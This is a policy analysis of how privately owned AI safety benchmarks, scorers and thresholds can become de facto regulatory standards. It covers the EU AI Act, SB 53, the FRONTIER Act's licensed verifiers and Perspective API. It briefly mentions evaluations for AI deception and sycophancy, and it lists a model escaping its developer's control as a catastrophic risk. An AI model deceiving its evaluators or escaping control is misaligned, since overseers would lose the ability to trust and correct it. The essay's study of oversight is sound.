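# Privately owned measurement tools as de facto standards in AI safety regulation

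## What a measuring tool for AI safety is, and how a private one becomes a standard

AI safety testing means giving an AI model questions or tasks and scoring what it does to judge how much harm it could cause. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, outside auditors use them to advise on release, and lawmakers have begun to write testing into their rules. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) describes similar efforts, some voluntary, in Britain and the United States.

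Companies, nonprofits and research groups own many of the tools that produce these scores, and the people who rely on a score often cannot inspect the tool behind it. This matters mainly if competent tools give substantially different answers, which depends on how many choices a tool involves and how much each choice changes the result.

### The parts of a tool

A measuring tool is everything that turns a model's behaviour into a score. It consists of questions, a scorer, a threshold and a way of adding up the results.

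The questions, which evaluators also call prompts or test items, may have a fixed answer key, as in a multiple-choice exam, or they may be open requests, such as a request for help with fraud. Open requests have no key, so the scorer must judge the answers. The scorer can be a classifier, a trained model that gives a text a label or a score, for example for toxicity. Often it is an LLM judge, a second language model with instructions for grading the first one's answers. The scorer then includes those instructions, the grading scale and any sample gradings, as well as the judging model.

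Scorers with the same purpose can use different criteria. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compares five safety benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. All five take their lists of harms from the usage policies of large AI providers. HarmEval's judge gives a yes-or-no rating of whether a response raises an ethical concern. HEx-PHI's judge rates from 1 to 5 how far the response goes along with a request that breaks policy. StrongREJECT combines non-refusal, specificity and convincingness into a score between 0 and 1. JailbreakBench counts a response as unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details, while ForbiddenQuestions counts almost anything that looks like an answer as unsafe. A vague and useless reply to a dangerous question would therefore probably count as safe on JailbreakBench and unsafe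 on ForbiddenQuestions.

If the scorer gives a number instead of a verdict, somebody has to pick a threshold above which an answer counts as unsafe. Suppose a model answers ten risky questions, and the scorer gives the answers 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, with higher numbers meaning more harm. At a threshold of 0.5, five of the ten answers are unsafe, a rate of 50%. At 0.7, only two are, and the rate falls to 20%, although the model, the questions and the scorer are the same. Now suppose a rival model scores 0.75 on four of its answers and 0.10 on the other six. Its unsafe rate is 40% at either threshold, so it ranks as the safer model at 0.5 and the more dangerous one at 0.7. A company that could choose the threshold after seeing the scores could pick the one that favored its own model.

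Combining the results also involves choices. Averaging the raw scores in the invented example, without a threshold, gives 0.47 for the first model and 0.36 for its rival. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, suggests averages for typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk. If a model gets several attempts at each question, an evaluator can count the question as solved when one attempt succeeds, or when most do. The difference is large for a dangerous capability, since a malicious user may need only one success. Some tools then combine whole benchmarks. HELM Safety reports a single average over five of them, which readers commonly take as a measure of model safety, according to *Searching for "Harmful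 Refusal"* (2026).

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use a simple failure rate, like the one in the example, as their main or only result. Such a rate counts an insult and a workable weapon design equally. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

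### Construct validity

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that AI benchmarks indirectly measure abstract things, such as toxicity, deception and safety. This makes them different from a ruler, because nobody disputes what length is. Researchers call the abstract thing a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a tool measures the construct it is said to measure.

To establish that a tool measures what it is meant to measure, its makers first have to define a term such as "toxic" precisely enough that two people applying the definition would mostly agree. They then design questions and a scorer to fit the definition, and look for evidence that the tool measures what they defined. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists the usual kinds of evidence. The questions should cover the whole domain. Scores should agree with those of other tools for the same construct (convergent validity)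 and should not merely track something else, such as general ability (discriminant validity). Ideally, they also predict what the model does once people use it. Consistent scores are not enough. A test of whether a model declines harmful requests might consistently give full marks to a model that declines every request, and the score would not show whether the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

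Evidence of this sort is often missing. *The Benchmark Trap* cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks, in which more than half used contested definitions or none, and just under half came with no argument or evidence for their validity. *EvalSafetyGap* cites the same review's finding that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes that many benchmarks are "largely useless", but the review's counts don't establish that, since a tool may work well even if its makers never showed that it does. The review also covers benchmarks in general, including many that academics published openly, so weak validity is not unique to private tools, though secrecy makes outsiders less likely to discover it.

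### Four properties that people run together

Objections to private tools often bundle several complaints, and it pays to separate them because they call for different remedies. A private body may own the tool. Outsiders may be unable to inspect it. Whoever maintains it may change it without giving the new version a number. And the party whose product the tool measures may control it or pay for it. The word "proprietary" usually suggests at least private ownership and restricted access, but each of the four can occur without the others:

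- Private ownership: Petri, a set of tests for deception, sycophancy and similar behaviour, now belongs to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, and it has open code, numbered releases and an owner independent of the AI developers, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports.
- No inspection: NIST (2026), the US government's measurement agency, runs a voluntary testing programme on data that it keeps from the developers, so the secrecy there is public.
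- Change without version numbers: anyone can read the tasks in OSWorld, a test of how well models operate a computer, yet Epoch AI, a research group, found that its makers had kept editing them, altering about a tenth of the instructions even after a major update.
- Control by the measured party: a public laboratory that lived on fees from the firms it tests would have this problem with open methods, numbered versions and no private owner.

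The last example is hypothetical, but Petri came close to it before May 2026, when the tool still belonged to Anthropic. Anthropic had used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The code was already open, so anyone could check it for errors. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) gave the new release a version number, and the UK AI Security Institute had used the tool in its own work. But Anthropic still decided which behaviours the official version looked for. The handover addressed that problem without making the tool more open, since little about it was secret. If a closed tool has an independent owner, the owner may have no reason to favour anyone, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the scorer works.

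The easiest remedy is to give each version of the tool a number, so that readers can see when last year's score and this year's came from different versions, even if only the owner can inspect them.

### Why private tools exist

Evaluators have good reasons to use private tools, most obviously money. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts from developers, testing firms, universities and civil society in early 2024. The obstacles it lists include the time, labour and cost of testing, and the difficulty of recruiting people who know enough about a given danger to test for it. Two years later, the International Network still expects outside evaluators often to lack resources, and it does not specify which of its recommended steps they should drop when they cannot do them all. A finished tool that somebody else maintains saves such evaluators the expense of building and maintaining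 their own. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends automated benchmarks particularly where time, expertise or resources are short.

Private groups also move faster than committees. A test stops being useful once the leading models all score near the top, and its makers must then replace it. OSWorld had a major overhaul in July 2025 and a second numbered edition in June 2026, according to its project page, *OSWorld*. US federal agencies, by comparison, are instructed to review the standards in their regulations every three to five years.

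Some test questions also need to stay secret, because a model trained on them has in effect seen the exam in advance. A held-out set (test material that its owner keeps back) guards against this. This is a good reason to hide questions from developers, which NIST does as a public body, but it gives no obvious reason to hide the scorer or the threshold from a regulator.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews also suggested that existing tests serve corporate needs or academic curiosity more than the interests of the public or of regulators. This is unsurprising when the people who build the tests are the people who first needed them. It does little harm while the tests stay in research, but it becomes a problem when a tool built for one purpose becomes the standard for another.

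### Three routes to becoming a standard

A de facto standard is a tool that everyone is expected to use in practice, although no law names it. Tools most often become de facto standards through habit. Researchers want to compare their results with earlier ones, which is simplest if they use the same tool. Each paper that does so gives the next author another reason to do the same, and no one has to decide that the tool is good enough for regulation. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, argue that Google's toxicity classifier, Perspective API, became the standard because it was free, fast and already the common reference point, whether or not it was the most valid tool available.

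A regulator can also write a tool into a rule. US federal agencies follow *Circular No. A-119*, a directive from the White House budget office (OMB), last revised in 2016. Agencies must prefer "voluntary consensus standards", which come from bodies whose procedures offer openness, a balance of interests, due process, a right of appeal and general agreement. If no suitable consensus standard exists, agencies may use others, and the Circular recommends considering those that are "widely utilized in the marketplace". The 1998 version explicitly listed company standards and de facto standards among the alternatives. A tool's wide use, even if it spread through habit, can therefore be a reason to write it into a federal rule.

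Two further provisions would make this easier for an AI safety test. First, agencies should consider whether affected parties can obtain a standard at reasonable cost and whether the public needs access to it to scrutinise the agency's programme, but a failure on one or more of these counts does not by itself rule the standard out. Second, OMB expects agencies to scrutinise "primarily empirical" methods of measurement less than standards with less objective content. A toxicity score looks empirical, but its scorer and threshold depend on a judgement about what counts as toxic, which an agency could easily miss.

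The remaining route is through a private assessor. Lawmakers can leave the choice of test to a government-licensed body, which some American bills call an independent verification organization, and that body's method then determines who passes. The method becomes a de facto standard if there are only one or two such bodies, and even a larger number may well converge on the same tests. The International Network advises outside evaluators to start by surveying public benchmarks, notes that popular testing software includes many of them, and treats earlier results on the same benchmark as useful for checking one's own. This is sensible advice for a small organisation, but it also steers evaluators toward the benchmarks already in common use.

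### Tests that pass for agreed standards

Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, an essay in the Yale Journal of Law and Technology, that companies and officials talk about AI tests as if people had already agreed on a standard. They call this the standards metaphor. Formal technical standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, are mostly voluntary. They have authority because experts in the subject wrote them and the affected parties had a say, under rules about voting, representation and objections. In other industries people agree on a standard before testing whether a product meets it, whereas in AI the tests come first.

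Abdu and Jacobs cite public statements as evidence. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made evaluations central to its work. OpenAI describes itself as "leading the way in safety" and cites its own evaluations as part of the reason. In evidence to the US Senate, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI testing with the testing of aircraft and cars, and said that AI testing was in its infancy and needed funding. Abdu and Jacobs read that comparison as a way of delaying regulation while keeping industry expertise at its centre. It could equally be an accurate description of the state of testing.

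The essay is most convincing when it argues that a company can pick the tests on which its model does well and still claim the authority of a standard, because new benchmarks appear constantly and nobody has agreed which ones suit which purpose. Its evidence about regulators is weaker. The quotations show how people talk about evaluations, but not how often officials have relied on a score because they wrongly believed it had consensus support. The essay also draws too clean a line between tests and standards. OMB's definition of a standard expressly includes "test methods and sampling procedures", so a benchmark can be a standard in the government's sense. Most benchmarks, however, lack a consensus process, and a private owner has no duty to provide one.

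Government evaluators have started to agree on how to run a test, though NIST wrote in January 2026 that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". Agreeing on what a test should count as harmful, and at what score, is a separate task. Abdu and Jacobs want the public and experts in the particular harm to join AI specialists in reaching that agreement before the evaluations. They do not expect better procedure to settle everything, because industry has often dominated conventional standards bodies too, and deciding whose safety counts is political whoever writes the test.

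## What laws and bills say about whose tests count

No law or bill discussed here names a private benchmark or classifier that AI developers must use. The laws already in force mostly let the developer choose the test, and some newer bills would let a government-licensed private verifier choose it instead. Either way, a private tool could become the legal standard in practice. How much that matters depends on who approves the tool and who can inspect it afterwards.

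### Laws that leave the choice to the developer

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The Act does not list the tools, and evaluators have standardised very few. In practice, the developer picks them, and the European Commission's AI Office judges afterwards whether the choice was good enough. If most developers use a certain benchmark, a company that leaves it out will find it harder to argue that its testing reflects the state of the art.

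The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail for developers that sign it to show compliance. It mentions kinds of test, such as question sets and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, but no particular product. Signatories should normally bring in independent outside evaluators, whom they choose themselves. For each model, signatories send the AI Office a report with evaluation results and random samples of the model's answers, while the public may get only a summary. The AI Office can score the samples again with a different tool, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If the testing falls short, the developer can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but Article 55 puts no duty on the owner of a faulty scorer.

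California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates disclosure more than testing. Frontier model developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which thresholds they use and how they involve outside assessors. When they release a model, they must summarise the results of their risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, such as breaking its own framework or making a false statement about catastrophic risk. But a developer that follows its framework and honestly reports the score from a poor-quality test has probably broken no rule.

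New York's RAISE Act came closer to regulating the tools themselves. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. Replicating a test requires its questions, scorer and threshold, so such a duty covers the tool as well as the score. The developer still chooses the test, though, and keeping a record does not make it public. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. As in California, the developer pays the fines.

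### The case for licensed verifiers

These laws rely on the developer to choose sensible tests, or on officials to notice when it hasn't. In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an alternative called "regulatory markets", which they developed in a 2023 paper. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI and can't revise them fast enough, while companies that regulate themselves aren't accountable to anyone. In their scheme, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show they would achieve it. Developers must hire one of these regulators. The regulators compete for clients, which gives them a reason to find cheaper and better ways of testing. The government withdraws the licence of any regulator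 whose clients miss the target.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, arrived at a similar design in 2025, mainly out of concern about lawsuits. He thinks courts are a poor place to decide, case by case and after the harm, how careful an AI developer should have been. Under his proposal, government-authorised private bodies would certify developers that opt in, and certified developers would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted the idea in state legislatures, calling the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). It argues that elected officials should decide which harms to prevent and that specialists should design the tests and keep them up to date.

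California's SB 813, which Fathom backed in 2025, was an early attempt to write private certification of AI models into law. The state would have designated the certifying bodies, and a certified developer would have gained a legal defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Whether an injured person recovered damages could therefore have depended on a private body's test. The bill stalled in the state senate.

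The argument about speed and expertise is a good one, and the short life of benchmarks supports it. The assumption that a government can judge private regulators by their results is weaker. This works if accidents are frequent enough to count. Suppose that models approved by a good verifier cause one catastrophe every fifty years on average, and models approved by a poor verifier cause one every ten. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then about 90% under the good verifier and about 61% under the poor one, so five such years would be weak evidence that a verifier was good. Officials would have to look at the verifier's tests instead, which takes some of the expertise they supposedly lack. Judging a test is probably easier than inventing one, though, and near misses are more common than catastrophes, so the scheme could still work, depending on how much of the tests officials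 can see.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a federal version of the model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. Their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), presents it as a uniform national standard to replace a patchwork of state rules.

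The bill has not become law. As of early September, the House had referred it to two committees and taken no further action (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted a committee session in September to amend it (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, no AI bill had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The provisions below come from the July text and may well change. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

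The bill requires only "very large" frontier developers to retain an IVO. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It counts as very large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A company that had spent $20 billion but earned $4 billion would be exempt, however capable its models were. The official in charge, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The duty starts a year after the first IVO with room for a client gets its licence, so it would never start if nobody qualified.

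Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the same period face a lighter requirement. They must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety framework. The auditor needs no licence and, unlike an IVO, does not have to judge whether the framework is adequate.

An organisation applying for a licence as an IVO must submit a plan with the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The plan must also explain how the applicant will keep them current, how it will have developers correct problems, and which subcontractors it will use. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Panels of experts on particular risks may advise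 on the decision.

The bill puts a real check on private tools, because an official has to approve them before they count. But it does not say what evidence would show that a benchmark is adequate. It does not require an error rate, a comparison with another tool or any other evidence of construct validity. The Under Secretary could ask for such evidence in the regulations, which must set minimum requirements for assessments, or could accept a benchmark because it is well known.

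**The independence finding.** The Under Secretary must also find that the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry. The regulations must require IVOs to report their funding and revenue and to audit their own staff and leadership for conflicts of interest. Subcontractors that carry out part of an assessment come under the same rules, but a company that only sells or lends the IVO a benchmark might not count as a subcontractor, since it performs no part of the assessment. Because the finding concerns the applicant, an independent IVO could apparently use a tool that an AI developer owns, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Petri when Anthropic still owned it. Developers choose, and presumably pay, their own verifiers, and the bill leaves the question of how to handle this to the regulations.

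The IVO judges whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve an acceptable level of risk mitigation. The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage through certain routes, such as help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model's escape from control. The IVO's job therefore centres on tests for dangerous capabilities and does not include tests for toxic language.

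No benchmark measures whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO has to estimate the probability of disaster from a test score and then weigh that against the good the model might do, with very little data for either step. Suppose two IVOs run the same test and consider the same incident, one that would kill 10,000 people. If one puts the yearly probability at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 100,000, the first expects ten deaths a year and the second expects 0.1. They could easily reach opposite verdicts, even if they agreed about the benefits and about every answer the model gave. The Under Secretary's approval of their benchmarks would not settle the disagreement unless the plans also fixed how to interpret the scores.

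The developer must give the IVO timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records, though it may impose reasonable security measures. The IVO must report at least every six months and describe its methods and any limits on its access. It sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't get a finished report changed before the government sees it. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix the problems, and the IVO has seven days to say whether the fixes are adequate.

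If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the IVO must file another report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. Such information would presumably include a newly discovered bug in the IVO's own scorer, although the requirement seems intended mainly for changes in the model.

The Under Secretary can order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" the findings of an earlier one. Reproducing a finding means running the same test again to see whether the result is the same. Validating it could mean running a different test to see whether it supports the same conclusion. A second IVO can use its own tools to validate a finding in this way. To reproduce a score, however, it needs the first IVO's questions, scorer and threshold, and the bill does not expressly require the first IVO to give these to a competitor. The Under Secretary could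 order the first IVO to repeat its own assessment, but any mistake built into the scorer would recur.

### What each party would see of an IVO's tools

The bill covers access to the developer's secrets in more detail than access to the verifier's. The table shows what the July text implies for the IVO's own tools.

| Material | Under Secretary | Developer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence plan, with benchmarks and metrics | Sees it before granting a licence | No rule | No duty to publish; ordinary freedom-of-information law may apply |
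| Description of methods in each report | Sees it in full | Sees it in full | Sees it after redactions |
| Questions, scorer and raw results | Can request them if they count as "supporting materials" | No rule | No right to see them; exempt from freedom-of-information requests once the Under Secretary has them |
| Notice that a tool has changed | No express duty, but each report must describe the methods used | No express duty, but it receives the same report | Only what the published report shows |

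Under the bill, the Under Secretary and the Attorney General can demand the unredacted report and its "supporting materials", and both the IVO and the developer must keep these for five years. The bill does not define "supporting materials", which could cover the full question set and the scorer's code, or only the results and working notes. An IVO that rents its scorer from another company over the internet, as users of commercial LLM judges do, has the texts it sent and the scores it got back, but no copy of the scorer to give the regulator. If the owner replaced the model behind the service, nobody could run the old version again.

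An IVO that runs its test questions on the developer's computers reveals them to the developer unless the two have arranged otherwise, so a held-out set may not stay secret. Six-monthly testing makes this problem worse, since any questions the IVO reuses may have leaked the first time. The bill lets developers protect their confidential information from the IVO, but it has no matching provision to keep the IVO's test material from the developer. An IVO could write such protection into its contract or its licence plan.

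The public must rely on the developer for access to the report. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, privacy and its methods of preventing risk, but only as far as is reasonably necessary. The published version must describe and justify the redactions. The Under Secretary must review a redaction if the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks it is too broad. Researchers and members of the public cannot start a review.

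The bill leaves unclear whose trade secrets qualify. It allows developers to protect a trade secret "of such developer" in their own publications, but the passage on IVO reports lists "trade secrets" without specifying an owner. An IVO, or a company that sold it a benchmark, could argue that this difference lets the published report leave out the details of its tool. Readers would then learn that a model had passed a test, but not what the test involved.

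Freedom-of-information requests would not help much. The bill exempts the reports, summaries and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives under its section on verification. The exemption may not cover the licence plan, which falls under a separate section on licensing. But existing law protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and an IVO that sells its methods would have good reason to invoke that protection.

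The Secretary of Commerce faces tighter rules when the government acts against a model. The Secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and an IVO that finds such a risk must refer the case within 72 hours. A provisional order can come before any technical assessment, but lasts at most 45 days. Before making a final order, the Secretary must apply any relevant methods that the department has published. If the developer asks for a hearing, it gets all the information behind the order. The Secretary must also report changes in the published methods to Congress at least twice a year. A similar duty to report changes would suit the IVOs' tools and add little work, since the regulator already receives a report every six months.

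States could not easily fill these gaps. The bill would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including outside audits and the disclosure of benchmarks and thresholds for catastrophic-risk tests. The word "new" makes it uncertain whether California and New York could keep enforcing their existing laws. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group ARI objected to this limit and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public confidentially report a "critical safety incident", such as a model escaping its developer's control, but an employee who knew that a test was badly flawed would have no incident to report until something went wrong.

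### Who answers for a wrong result

Suppose an IVO's scorer marks workable instructions for a biological weapon as harmless, the IVO finds the developer's safeguards adequate, and somebody uses the model to kill a hundred people. Under the July text, the victims' families could not sue the IVO for negligence. A licensed IVO is immune from claims for losses that arise when a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed comes true. The sole exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, so the owner of a destroyed building would have no claim against the IVO. The families would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and they would lose if the IVO had acted consistently with its obligations and the Under Secretary's rules. They also could not demand internal documents until the court had dealt with any early motion to dismiss the case.

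The bill gives the developer no comparable immunity. For violations of many of the verification rules, it fines developers up to $1 million a day. It forbids an IVO to knowingly misrepresent material facts but sets no fine for doing so. Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) likewise describes the penalty as one for "developer violations". The general criminal law on false statements to federal agencies would presumably still apply.

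The sponsors may have reasoned that few organisations would offer verification if a single missed danger could bankrupt them. This is plausible because a catastrophe could cause damage thousands of times greater than an IVO's revenue. A compromise seems possible, such as capped liability for negligence. As it stands, the only serious penalty an IVO faces for an honest but careless mistake in a scorer is losing its licence.

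The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if the IVO's plan is materially misleading, if technology has made its methods obsolete, or if the IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if a model that the IVO verified fails to reach the acceptable level, unless the IVO had identified the failure and the developer did not make the recommended corrections. An IVO can protect itself under this rule by listing as many problems as possible, but clients will prefer a verifier that lists few. It is hard to say which pressure would be stronger, and it probably depends on how often the Under Secretary actually revokes licences.

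### Connecticut's smaller experiment

Connecticut's SB 5 applies the same idea more cautiously. OLR's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), the legislative research office's analysis of the bill as amended in April, describes a pilot programme for up to five IVOs that takes effect in July 2027 and ends in June 2030. The same amendment removed a "safe harbor" programme from the bill.

Applicants have more freedom than under the federal bill. Each one names the risks it will evaluate, proposes what level of each is acceptable, and chooses the metrics, the target levels and the data behind those targets. It must also describe how it will check whether verified models continue to meet the targets, for example by explaining how its methods fit with guidance from NIST or international standards bodies. The state's consumer protection commissioner then signs an agreement with each successful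 applicant that fixes the scope of its programme and sets minimum standards for verification. Five IVOs could still define acceptable risk in five ways, so a model verified by one might fail with another. This could be an advantage in a pilot, because the state could compare methods if more than one IVO tested for the same risk.

In Connecticut, a developer can use a pass as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only if the harm falls within the approved scope of the verification. A developer that acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored its corrections can't use the pass at all. A pass also has no effect in enforcement actions by the attorney general or state agencies. SB 813 would have made a certificate a defence. A Connecticut court may only consider a pass and decide how much weight it deserves, so a mistaken test does less damage than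 it would have under SB 813.

IVOs must share data with the attorney general and report every year. The agreement must also require participation to be "transparent to the public", but the analysis mentions no duty to publish a benchmark or scorer. An IVO must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to it, but there is no matching requirement for a material change to the test. The commissioner can withdraw approval if the verification process is ineffective or misleading, or if a verified model causes the kind of harm that the programme was meant to prevent and that harm reflects a material deficiency in its methods.

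The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only eighteen months after it begins. That is enough time to learn whether companies take part and what verification costs, but not to learn from injuries whether the IVOs' tests work, unless the risks they choose are fairly common. An evaluator could learn more by giving all the IVOs the same model answers to score and comparing the results. The planned evaluation would allow this but does not require it.

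### How a private tool could still become the standard

Several of these texts favour tools that are already popular. The EU refers to the state of the art, and California asks developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". The FRONTIER Act would have large developers do the same with "widely-accepted" national, international and industry methods. None of these provisions requires a particular product, but a developer that chooses the usual benchmark has less to explain.

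The FRONTIER Act would also let the Under Secretary name a benchmark in the minimum requirements for assessments. The government would have to publish a draft of those requirements for comment, so outsiders could at least object that they could not inspect the tool. OMB's preference for consensus standards would count against a private benchmark but would not rule it out.

Benchmarks could also become de facto standards less visibly, through licensing, because the bill requires public comment on regulations but not on individual licence plans. Once the Under Secretary has approved one plan, the next applicant can reduce its risk of rejection by proposing the same benchmarks, and a developer can prepare for them whichever IVO it expects to hire. The provision on obsolete methods discourages IVOs from keeping outdated tests, since they can lose their licences for doing so, but it works only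 if someone notices that a test is outdated.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, would report to Congress each year on the IVO market. The report would have to cover the number of IVOs, their capacity, the barriers to entry and their independence from the industry. It would not have to cover whether their tests agree or which tools they share, so five IVOs could look like a competitive market even if all five relied on the same private benchmark.

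## The record of one private tool: Google's Perspective API, 2017 to 2026

No licensed verifier has started work yet, so nobody knows how well such a system would cope with a shared private benchmark. The closest precedent is Perspective API, a toxic-language classifier that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 and plans to shut down on 31 December 2026. Researchers studying toxic language relied heavily on it for almost ten years. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study it, and other researchers have tested it in several languages, so its faults are unusually well documented.

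### What the tool did and why it spread

Perspective is an API, a service that other programs call over the internet. A program sends it a short text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1 in about a tenth of a second, but users never get a copy of the model that produces the score. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The service also scores insults, threats, profanity, severe toxicity and attacks on identity, though researchers mostly use only the toxicity score. Jigsaw trained the model on 38 million records and supports 18 languages.

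Perspective launched in 2017, when platforms and academics both wanted a way to find abuse automatically. That year Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. Jigsaw charged nothing for Perspective and raised usage limits on request, which made studies of millions of posts affordable. Google's name also helped Perspective spread, as did the *New York Times*'s adoption of a moderation tool built with Jigsaw. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day.

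Perspective then became part of the standard tests for language models. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) introduced 100,000 sentence openings. A language model continues each one, and Perspective scores the continuation. HELM, Stanford's large public comparison of language models, included this test. After that, a developer who wanted to compare a new model with earlier ones had to use Perspective too.

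In 83 of the 241 papers, researchers used Perspective as a baseline to compare with their own classifier. Another 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 to filter the data that language models learn from, and 61 to evaluate language models. The remaining 18 are critiques. These counts are approximate because one author sorted the papers by hand, and a check with a language model gave the same category in only 80% of cases. The review also covers only a fraction of the literature. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1,400 documents on Google Scholar mentioned the tool by January 2024. Perspective produced or shaped the results of the 140 papers on measurement, filtering and evaluation, so any error in the tool could have affected their findings.

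The 83 baseline papers provide less validation than a reader might expect from so many papers. They check whether Perspective agrees with the labels in some dataset. Hartmann and colleagues point out that datasets labelled for toxicity usually use Jigsaw's own labelling scheme, so agreement shows that the model learned the scheme but not that the scheme captures toxicity.

### What a score meant

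Jigsaw gave the people who labelled its training data a looser definition of toxicity than the one it gave its users. Under the published definition, a comment has to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. The labelling instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic on either ground alone. Friendly swearing between friends could therefore count as toxic under the labelling instructions but not under the published definition, because it is unlikely to make anyone leave. Researchers who quoted the published definition were describing something slightly different from what the model had learned.

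Hartmann and colleagues also doubt the definition itself. They cite a field experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media, which suggests that toxicity can hold people's attention. This evidence is weaker than they imply, since a person may spend longer on a platform because of its fights and still leave a discussion in which somebody insulted them.

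The more serious problem is that researchers used the score to measure things it was never meant to measure, including hate speech, political incivility and the safety of language models. The review cites a test in which Gervais and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of Congress. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that the tool flags, and a perfect tool gets 1.

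Read as a probability, a Perspective score can overstate the chance that a comment is toxic, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments in which half were toxic, a much larger share than on an ordinary forum. Suppose the set had 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless comments, and that 80 of the toxic ones and 20 of the harmless ones scored about 0.8. In that set, 80% of the comments with this score are toxic. Now take a forum with 1,000 toxic comments and 19,000 harmless ones. If the model behaves in the same way, 80 toxic and 380 harmless comments will score about 0.8, so only 17% of the comments with that score are toxic. This doesn't affect studies that only compare which of two comments scores higher, but it matters a great deal for studies that count every comment above a threshold as toxic.

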